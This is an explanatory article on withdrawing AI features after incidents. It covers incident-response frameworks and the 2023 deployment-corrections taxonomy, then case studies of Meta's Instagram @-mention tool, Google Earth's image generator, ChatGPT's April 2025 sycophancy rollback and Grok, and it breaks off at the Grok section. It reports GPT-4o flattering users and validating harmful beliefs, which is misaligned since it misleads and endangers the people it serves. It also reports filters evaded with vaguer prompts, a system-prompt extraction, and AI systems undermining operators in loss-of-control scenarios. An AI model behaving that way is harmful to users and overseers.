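# Switching off an AI feature after an incident, and what organisations give up by doing it

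## What it means to switch off an AI feature

An AI feature is a part of a product that relies on a machine-learning model, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, a button that summarises email or an image generator inside a social network. It may also be an agent, an AI system that acts through tools and accounts with little or no approval of each step. When such a feature starts to do harm, the company that runs it can often stop the harm long before it can explain it, by withdrawing the feature, disabling part of it or going back to an earlier version. A switch-off is any deliberate withdrawal of an AI capability from some or all users, whether temporary or permanent. The term excludes accidental outages and repairs that leave the capability running.

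### Incident response, and why diagnosis comes second

Switching off an AI feature is usually one step in incident response, the organised work of detecting a failure, limiting its harm, finding the cause and restoring service. The practice comes from cybersecurity and from running large websites. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described it as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment keeps a failure from doing more damage, eradication removes its cause, and recovery restores normal service.

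Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaced NIST's incident response cycle with six functions. Govern, identify and protect are ongoing groundwork, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and teams mostly finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so teams have to apply lessons before it is complete. Nelson and colleagues also want a written policy on who may disconnect or shut down technology, and they note that an organisation's leaders may keep that decision for themselves where the service is critical.

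Engineers use "mitigation" to mean an action that reduces harm now, whether or not anyone understands the cause. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) argues for mitigating first by comparing two versions of the same outage. In one, the engineer on call applies a mitigation soon after the alert, which ends the users' trouble, and then investigates. In the other, the engineer investigates first, and users suffer until the problem has been diagnosed and a proper fix found and installed. Diagnosis is very hard to speed up, because engineers mostly avoid creating problems that are easy to find, but a team can prepare a few mitigations that don't depend on it. The most common is a rollback, which returns a live system to an earlier version that the team knows to work. Mace, a Google engineer, would therefore judge a team by its time to mitigate rather than its time to fix. *Effective Troubleshooting*,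 in Google's own handbook, likewise tells engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause first.

The rule has limits, some of which Mace acknowledges. The responder still needs a rough idea of the kind of failure, because moving traffic off a server with a bad new release doesn't help if the next server receives the same release half an hour later. Many teams also believe they have a safe rollback and learn otherwise during an outage.

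A more awkward problem is that switching off a feature hastily can destroy the record of what went wrong. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends first securing the logs and recording the model versions, while pausing access where possible. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from a body of companies, agencies and academics, also puts forensic copies before containment. The risk to evidence probably matters less than it seems when a feature does harm by the minute, provided the operator was already keeping logs. But operators often don't keep them. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents notes that AI products tend to keep little data for privacy reasons, which leaves responders with less to work from.

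### What is different about an AI feature

In ordinary software, an engineer can replay the input that caused a failure, find the faulty line, patch it, and replay the input to confirm the repair. With a language model, each of those steps becomes unreliable. The same prompt may produce a different answer when it is run again. The cause may lie in a combination of training data, later fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's words, and investigators may narrow it down without isolating a single defect.

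Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take a dangerous dose. The pharmacy can block that exact question, but customers can phrase it in thousands of other ways, and a filter broad enough to catch them all will also refuse many harmless questions. Microsoft accepts block lists in the first hour but calls them "a losing proposition as a permanent solution".

A gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of bad outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore sets a test of whether a team can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. Over the next 24 hours the team extends the block to related variants, while fixing the problem at its source takes days or weeks. The team monitors the system after each stage, because one successful test cannot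 show that a model's behaviour has changed for good.

A second difference is that one model may serve many surfaces, which are the places where people interact with it, such as an app, a website or a bot that replies to posts. A fault in the model can appear on all of them at once, so an operator who closes the surface where the complaints began may leave the same fault active on others. However, the operator can also close only the surface where the harm is worst and keep the rest.

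Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Most AI products give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's message and that the operator can change quickly. Other software controls how much of the conversation the model receives. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had problems with both in the spring of 2026. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt to make the agent less wordy. InfoQ (2026) reported that the line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100, and that weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in quality.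 Broader tests then found a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

It was easy to remove but harder to find, because these two faults and a changed default setting each affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) stressed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves were not to blame. The system prompt line made both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 perform worse, so going back to the older model would not have fixed that fault.

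### Where an operator can cut

Organisations usually switch off an AI feature with a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen users without a new software release. For agents and connected assistants, the access token matters as much. This stored credential lets one piece of software act inside another without a password each time, and revoking it cuts the connection regardless of what the model does next.

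The table is ordered roughly from narrow to broad. Its real cases come from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The others are simple illustrations.

| What the operator cuts | Example | What stays on |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of request | A filter stops a coding assistant from returning anything that looks like malware | All other requests |
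| A tool or credential | An office assistant loses the token that lets it send email | Drafting and answering questions |
| A user group | OpenAI blocked particular IP addresses | Access for everyone else |
| A country | OpenAI blocked access from Italy in 2023 | Access from other countries |
| A function | OpenAI took its detector of AI-written text offline because of low accuracy | OpenAI's other services |
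| A model version | A chatbot goes back to last month's model | The whole product, with its older behaviour |
| The whole product | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output | Nothing |

A partial restriction is any measure before the last row that applies only to certain users, countries, functions or kinds of request. The order of the rows is only approximate, because blocking a popular product in one large country affects more people than removing a minor function everywhere.

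The fallback is what users get while the AI feature is off, such as a person, an older model or a plain search box. A dependency is a person, workflow or other system that stops working properly when the feature is switched off.

### The 2023 taxonomy and what came after it

Much of this vocabulary comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who called the restrictions a developer can place on a model after release "deployment corrections" and sorted them into five categories. User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list. Frequency limits cap how many prompts a model accepts, or how many people and applications may use it. Capability restrictions weaken the model, for example with an output filter or a shorter context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Use restrictions forbid high-stakes applications or remove tools such as web browsing.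 Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power and destroying the model's files.

The categories only partly match the table above. A country block is a user restriction, but a frequency limit has no row because it slows the harm without cutting anyone off. Returning to an earlier model is often the obvious first move for a consumer product, but it has no category of its own and appears mainly as a fallback for customers.

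The paper's process has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a correction, decides who has authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers whose safety depends on the model. During monitoring, the developer gathers data on those triggers and separates real incidents from false alarms. Execution is the restriction itself, and here the paper distinguishes containment from remediation. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, closing the account contains the incident, unless the design is already in circulation. Remediation means changing the model so that it no longer gives such help, which takes experiment and testing. In recovery, the developer decides whether to bring the model back and reviews why nobody foresaw the problem.

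O'Brien and colleagues don't settle who should have the authority to shut a model down, but they point to the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. One of their hypothetical scenarios shows why this might matter. A model begins giving unrelated answers between one and two in the morning. Access closes automatically for all but a few essential users once more than 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. With the chief executive and the head of security both asleep, the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

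All this assumes that the developer still controls access, as it does when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers. The paper says its restrictions are largely unenforceable for models whose files anyone can download, and the same goes for a stolen model. It was also written with catastrophes such as mass deaths in mind, whereas the real shutdowns it could cite were over offensive or false output. Besides Tay, it cites Galactica, a language model that Meta withdrew after three days because it generated false information. The tools work well enough for these lesser harms, but the thresholds for using them probably need to change, because a company will not set the same bar for an embarrassing chatbot as for a biological weapon.

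Later frameworks mostly add detail about which part of a system to switch off and who does it. The Coalition for Secure AI matches containment to the type of system. Responders reset the memory of a chatbot that remembers past conversations, quarantine the documents that a system looks things up in, or disable an agent's tools. The coalition also gives a sample division of roles that is unusually specific about taking a model offline. The incident commander is accountable for the decision, an AI engineer carries it out, the legal team advises beforehand, and the communications team is told.

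The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute, addresses the danger of shutting down too much. It argues that models, data and outside services are so entangled that responders struggle to find the right unit to isolate. If they can control a system but cannot see inside it, they tend to shut down all of it. The institute recommends building systems so that responders can act on the smallest possible unit, for example by switching to another model or disconnecting one outside service. This is persuasive, but a narrow shutdown requires some diagnosis, and a team that hasn't had time to make one in the first hour is left with a broad shutdown.

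Two other proposals deal with systems that act faster than people can respond. *AIR* (2026) builds containment, recovery and eradication into the loop in which an agent runs, so that the response starts without a person on call. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control, and divides them by cause. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock markets, which trip and reset quickly. For a system that is working to undermine its operators, he wants deliberate, escalating measures, with containment kept in place until the threat is gone. Practice seems to lag behind all these plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

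### What a switch-off can cost

The most visible loss is revenue, from cancelled subscriptions or credits owed to business customers. Users may lose work in progress or a routine they had built around the feature. Removing the feature can damage trust, although repeated failures also wear it down, as *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues) reports of ordinary outages. The operator also stops collecting data on real use, including data that might have revealed the cause of the incident. While the feature is off, customers can move to a competitor whose product still works, and some will stay there.

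## Image tools withdrawn within days: Instagram and Google Earth in 2026

Organisations give up relatively little by switching off a feature that people have had for only a few days, because hardly anyone has come to rely on it. In July 2026 Meta added an image tool to Instagram and Google added one to Google Earth, and each company withdrew its tool after an outcry. Meta's lasted a little over three days and Google's roughly 30 hours at most. Both companies kept the underlying image model running.

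Companies have been withdrawing AI products within days of launch for at least a decade. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, lasted about 16 hours in 2016. Meta's public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific work, lasted three days in 2022, although Meta kept the model available to researchers. Unlike these standalone products, the two tools withdrawn in 2026 were added to services people already used.

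### Meta's Instagram mentions

On July 7, 2026, Meta announced Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the model can restore an old family photo, redesign a room with real products or change a picture where the user has sketched on it. Meta later deleted the description of one function from that announcement, but Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) preserves the original wording. A user could type @ and the name of a public Instagram account, and Meta AI would use that account's photos to make a new image. Meta suggested using this for event invitations and mock-ups of creative projects.

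The default settings caused most of the trouble. Meta automatically included every adult with a public account and excluded private accounts and under-18s. Adults who objected had to find the setting and turn it off, or make their whole account private. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify people when someone made an image with their likeness. They therefore had no way of knowing whether anyone had used the feature on them.

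Objections grew over the next three days. Instagram users shared instructions for opting out, and the actor Hannah Einbinder urged people to follow them. On Thursday SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, recommended that its members and all other Instagram users opt out. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to ask for consent first, and the advocacy group Public Citizen called the function an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta initially defended the function. A spokesperson said adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks", and Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI lab, told Axios that the company was thinking about next steps.

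At 3:45 pm on Friday, July 10, just under 77 hours after the launch, Meta added a note to its announcement, writing that it had heard the feature "missed the mark, so it's no longer available". The note didn't name the decision-maker. Meta's timestamps show that the tool was available for less than half the week reported by Stan (2026) in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

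Meta removed only the @-mention function. It kept Muse Image, more than 30 new effects for Instagram Stories, and image generation in WhatsApp chats in some countries. The removal was narrower than the withdrawal of Tay but broader than CAA and SAG-AFTRA had requested. Both had asked for an opt-in, which would have kept the function for people who agreed to it. Meta didn't explain why it went further. One plausible reason is that an opt-in version would have started with almost no accounts to mention and taken longer to build than the function took to remove.

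Bueno Rebolledo and Dey noted in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Muse Image can take photos as input, so someone can presumably still save a picture from a public Instagram account and upload it by hand. Meta says the tool has protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, but those protections existed before the withdrawal too. Meta mostly removed the convenience of using other people's photos this way, and its own encouragement to do so. That was enough for SAG-AFTRA, whose spokesperson called the removal "the responsible thing to do".

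### Google's invented satellite pictures

Google released its tool less than three weeks later, on Thursday, July 30. Android Authority's *This new Google Earth feature will change how you explore the world* (2026) went up that day at 8:30 am Eastern time. Users of Google Earth on the web could zoom in on a place, press a button and type what they wanted to see. Nano Banana 2, Google's image model, then altered the real overhead view to match. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested showing pupils Pompeii as it looked in 78 AD, or adding a cabin to an empty lakeside plot. Google opened the tool worldwide on the first day, with no waiting list or vetting.

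Google had put some limits on the feature. Its user documentation, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, told people that they could save generated pictures only inside a Google Earth project and could not download them or share them elsewhere. Every picture carried a visible watermark and an invisible one, called SynthID, that software can detect. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reported that there was no visible mark, but Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* agrees with the documentation that there was one and adds that it was easy to crop out. Google also said that it blocked harmful topics.

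Most of these limits failed on the first day. Users could get a picture out of Google Earth by taking a screenshot. Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who investigates events using public sources, asked for images of a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, ran into the block on harmful topics but got past it with slightly vaguer prompts, according to Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* The news agency AFP generated an image of an Islamic State training camp in Syria. A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear weapons, placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

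On Thursday Google was still defending the tool, saying that anyone unsure about a picture could ask the Gemini app or Google Lens to look for the SynthID mark. This defence would be weak even if the mark always worked, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) is surely right that casual viewers won't go to the trouble. It didn't always work, either. Google's own checking tool found no SynthID in van Ess's fakes, and BBC Verify got Gemini to call its fakes real. An outside detector gave a screen recording of van Ess's fake imagery a 0.8% chance of being AI-generated.

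Tech Brew could still use the tool to place a nuclear plant in Iran when it published its story on Friday, July 31. By 2:15 pm Eastern time that day, NPR was reporting that Google had announced the tool's removal, a little under 30 hours after the first coverage of the launch. Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) put the interval at less than a day. That is probably slightly too short, because Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media was still posting about the tool in the present tense just after noon on Friday.

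Google said it removed image generation from Google Earth because people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world" and because some users were sharing screenshots that seemed to break its policies. It left the ordinary maps and satellite pictures unchanged. The fakes had never appeared in the main view that other people see. Nano Banana remained available elsewhere, including in the Gemini chatbot, so a forger could still alter a Google Earth screenshot there.

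### Whether the tools came back

Google said the withdrawal was temporary while it worked on "stronger guardrails". A week later, it did not immediately answer Hong's question about whether the tool would return, and it does not appear to have restored the tool since. There is a precedent for a return. According to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*, Google paused Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 after Gemini produced historically inaccurate ones, and later rebuilt the safeguards.

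Unlike Google, Meta did not promise to bring its tool back, which makes sense given what people objected to in each case. A better filter might stop many of the fake bomb craters in Google Earth, although the success of vaguer prompts suggests that it would have to be much stricter. No filter would have satisfied Meta's critics, who objected even to harmless pictures if the person in them had not agreed. Meta would have to change who was included by default, but the tool's usefulness depended on including nearly everyone.

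### Why removal cost so little

Meta and Google could both withdraw their tools without first diagnosing a fault. Meta's @-mention worked as designed, and people disliked the design. Google's filter was clearly too weak, but the company could remove the button without working out which prompts got through. By contrast, when Claude Code had faults that spring, Anthropic had to work out which of several overlapping changes were responsible before it could reverse them.

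People had also probably had too little time to form habits around the tools. This is an inference from how briefly the tools existed, because neither company's notice gives usage figures. Google acknowledged that "geospatial professionals" had found useful purposes for its tool, so a few people lost something. But they had worked without it on Wednesday and could return to the same methods on Saturday. An architect who had relied on it for a year would have had to replace client presentations and a working routine.

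Business customers had not built on either function. Meta was planning to offer Muse Image to advertisers "in the coming weeks", so it withdrew the @-mention before any campaign bought through its advertising tools could depend on it. Google presumably banned exporting pictures to prevent misuse. The ban was a poor safeguard, but it made the tool awkward to connect to other software or to a regular workflow.

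Withdrawing the tools returned each product to how it had been a few days earlier, with its main functions intact. Meta could even keep promoting Muse Image, since the @-mention was only one of many ways to use it. Grok's image editing, which its operator restricted in stages in 2026, was a harder case.

The companies still suffered some harm, mainly embarrassment. Muse Image was the first image generator from Meta's new AI lab, and much of the coverage in its first week was about a function that Meta had removed by Friday evening. Google had to withdraw a tool it had defended the day before. Neither company reported losing customers or revenue over the withdrawal, and a large loss seems unlikely.

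### What removal could not undo

Withdrawing an image generator doesn't remove the images people have already made with it. Metricool's *Meta Launches Muse Image* noted that an image made before someone opted out stayed up. When Meta ended the function in a note on July 10, it didn't mention existing pictures. Meta had never notified the people whose photos it used, so they could hardly ask for the removal of images they didn't know about. Google likewise had no control over screenshots on other companies' social networks.

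The possible damage to trust in satellite pictures is more serious and much harder to measure. Investigators often confirm where a video was filmed by matching its buildings and trees to Google Earth, and they publish a screenshot as proof. They also use Google Earth's dated archive to catch forgeries. When Russia's defence ministry produced satellite images about the 2014 downing of flight MH17, the investigative group Bellingcat compared them with that archive and showed the ministry's images were fabricated.

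Van Ess worries that an official confronted with a genuine picture of an atrocity can now dismiss it as AI. The official doesn't have to use the tool, van Ess wrote: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists." If that is right, removing the tool achieves little, because people still know that it existed, and many more learned of it through the outcry. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, likewise expects governments to reject real satellite images more often. One popular account on X went further, claiming "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of such imagery, as quoted in Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026).

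These are predictions and opinions, and nobody seems to have measured trust before and after. There is also good reason to doubt that 30 hours made a catastrophic difference, because such fakes already existed. Earlier in 2026, someone added AI-generated damage to a real Google Earth picture of the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain and passed it off as a strike in Qatar. Every parked car was in the same place as in the original. According to Deepfake Watch, the fake had 950,000 views before fact-checkers dealt with it.

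That fake took several manual steps, whereas Google's tool needed one sentence. Godin expected the easier method to produce many more fakes, and the withdrawal probably helped limit them by making forgers return to the slower method. The withdrawal could do much less for an investigator who has to persuade a sceptical court or reader that a Google Earth screenshot is real.

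## ChatGPT's flattering update and its rollback in April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them far too readily. Meta and Google could each remove one function and leave the rest of the product alone, but OpenAI could not, because the fault could surface in any conversation. It had to replace the model with an earlier version while people went on using ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

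Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that covers more than compliments. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some replies were silly, such as one saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes an alarming exchange in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

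OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. It spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback, while complaints spread online. On Sunday its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes Altman promising fixes, "some today and some this week". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Free users got the older model first, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

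### How users' approval entered the training

OpenAI starts each update from a model already trained on large amounts of text. It fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, several reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

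The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the primary signal scores honest criticism of a business plan at 8 out of 10 and gushing praise at 5, while the thumbs signal scores the criticism at 4 and the praise at 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the criticism scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If its share falls to half, the praise scores higher, by 7 to 6, even though the individual scores are unchanged. OpenAI has not published the actual weights of its reward signals.

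OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The owner of the business plan, for example, can click thumbs-up months before the business fails. The general mechanism was also familiar. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, traces sycophancy to reward models that learn to score agreement highly, which training then exploits. It cites earlier experiments in which sycophancy grew during training on human feedback.

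OpenAI called its explanation of this update an early assessment and said that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, and the problem seems to have come from combining them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This weighting was probably the largest factor, but OpenAI has published no experiment that separates it from the others.

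### The decision to launch

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test the model's personality and its ability in subjects such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge how it behaved, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one.

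Several candidate versions reached A/B testing in April. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations generally looked good too. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

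Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem before launch. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but that would suggest a weakness in the review.

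None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so people already knew how to test for it.

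OpenAI framed the choice as whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. The decision had some logic, because a company that let every uneasy tester veto a release would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to write a rough test for what bothered its testers. A few hundred prompts containing bad ideas and false beliefs would probably have shown the difference between the update and the older model.

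### Why popularity was a poor alarm

Users in the A/B test preferred HH to the version they had before and returned to it more often. By these measures, which had favoured the launch, a rollback would have made the product worse. A manager who looked only at daily use might have thought the rollback was the problem that needed fixing.

This problem is a general one, because people tend to rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones. The result was the same whether they read hypothetical scenarios or talked to a live model, and no personal trait that the researchers measured significantly changed the effect. Sycophancy is therefore likely to raise the approval ratings that an operator might rely on to detect it.

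OpenAI pulled HH quickly, partly because the fault was so obvious. Its most vocal users complained at once and mocked the chatbot in public. OpenAI says it was also watching internal signals, but does not say which ones changed. The previous version, released on March 27, was also flattering, though less so. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered that version too, yet OpenAI had left it live for four weeks. At the time, the company searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress.

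Six weeks later, on June 6, 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, after its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, it had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. The increase in flags was a better warning sign than a rise in returning users, which could mean that a chatbot had become either more useful or more flattering. More flagged content is a reason to investigate regardless of what users think of the product.

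### A prompt change first, then the older model

OpenAI began by editing the system prompt on Sunday night. Users learned the details only because someone had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its prompt before and after the change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced this with instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

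Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model at OpenAI, announced that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". The implied diagnosis was largely wrong. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and Willison noted reports that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. Editing the prompt was still a worthwhile mitigation, since staff could tell the model to stop flattering people without knowing why it did so.

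The prompt edit was also a weak remedy. OpenAI said that it mitigated "much of the negative impact" but published no measurement of this. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that changing a system prompt affects a model's output less than further training does. The edit gave OpenAI time to carry out the rollback, which replaced the model itself.

The rollback took about a day, even though OpenAI already had the older version in storage. The company said only that it wanted to manage stability and avoid introducing new problems. Presumably it had to load the old model onto many machines and move traffic across in stages, while keeping enough capacity to answer everyone. Free users got the old model back before paying users, which fits a staged return, and the original rollout had also run from Thursday into Friday. Taking ChatGPT offline could perhaps have stopped the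 flattery sooner, but hundreds of millions of people would have lost the whole service to avoid one more day of a fault that the new prompt had already reduced. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions that option.

At launch, the update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the interface that outside developers use to build their own products (Neowin, 2025). This made the rollback easier, because OpenAI could withdraw the update without risking breaking other companies' software.

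### What went with the update, and what OpenAI kept

A rollback removes the good changes along with the bad ones. The April update was meant to improve ChatGPT's timing in saving memories about a user, its problem-solving in science and maths, and its ability to guide a conversation towards a result. Altman thought it had "some very good parts". OpenAI released no benchmarks with it, so nobody outside the company can say how large those gains were. Users had the update for five days at most, and OpenAI could presumably reuse some of the work in a later version, so the loss was probably small.

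OpenAI restored the March version, known internally as GG, even though Altman had just described it as too sycophantic. GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

It is hard to establish how much harm the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not sort the cases by model version, and some of the conversations began before the April update. An even older model might have prevented some of the later cases, but it would have had its own faults.

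OpenAI made a more thorough repair in August 2025 with GPT-5. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The comparison was with GPT-4o as it stood more than three months after the rollback, so that model was evidently still quite sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

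### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Willison (2025) welcomed the detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, having found little in the company's first account. By the end of July, Georgetown Law had noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

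The evidence since then is strongest on testing. The GPT-5 figures show that OpenAI had built a sycophancy evaluation within about three months. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added evaluations of how its models handle mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models in August 2026, includes both subjects but has no separate sycophancy result, though OpenAI may still measure sycophancy privately. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a May 2026 launch message that lists sycophancy among the improvements.

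The promise to block launches is harder to judge. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI designed to be difficult, 96.7% of the previous default model's replies complied with its safety policies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the August 2026 models, 90.1% did, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI launched it anyway, reporting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online tests and would keep monitoring. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to that of April 2025, when OpenAI also had a worrying result before launch and a reassuring one from real users. This time, the online test measured harmful responses rather than whether people liked the model, which makes it much better evidence, though online tests can easily miss rare failures.

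OpenAI has only partly kept its word on communication. It announced the o4-mini rollback and gave the reason, and the next day it listed known limitations for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode. But its notes on several later changes to the default model's style, including those of February, March and May 2026, describe improvements but no limitations. An entry dated February 4 records that in January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time one model spent thinking, partly by accident.

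The published documents don't show whether expert testers now have more influence over launches. OpenAI still faces commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the memo linked to the announcement included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. More of OpenAI's internal records may become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, for its records on sycophancy and user retention.

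## Grok: replies disabled within a day in 2025, image editing restricted in stages in 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app and website, but many people come across it on X, the social network Musk also controls, where the @grok account replies in public to anyone who tags it. xAI has twice had to restrict Grok after serious harm. In July 2025 the reply bot started posting antisemitic messages, and xAI disabled it about 16 hours after the code change that caused them. Around New Year 2026 people used Grok to make huge numbers of sexualised images of women and children. xAI announced a block on such edits for all users 16 days after December 29, the first day covered by the largest estimate of how many images were made, but testers later got past it.

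### The reply bot in July 2025

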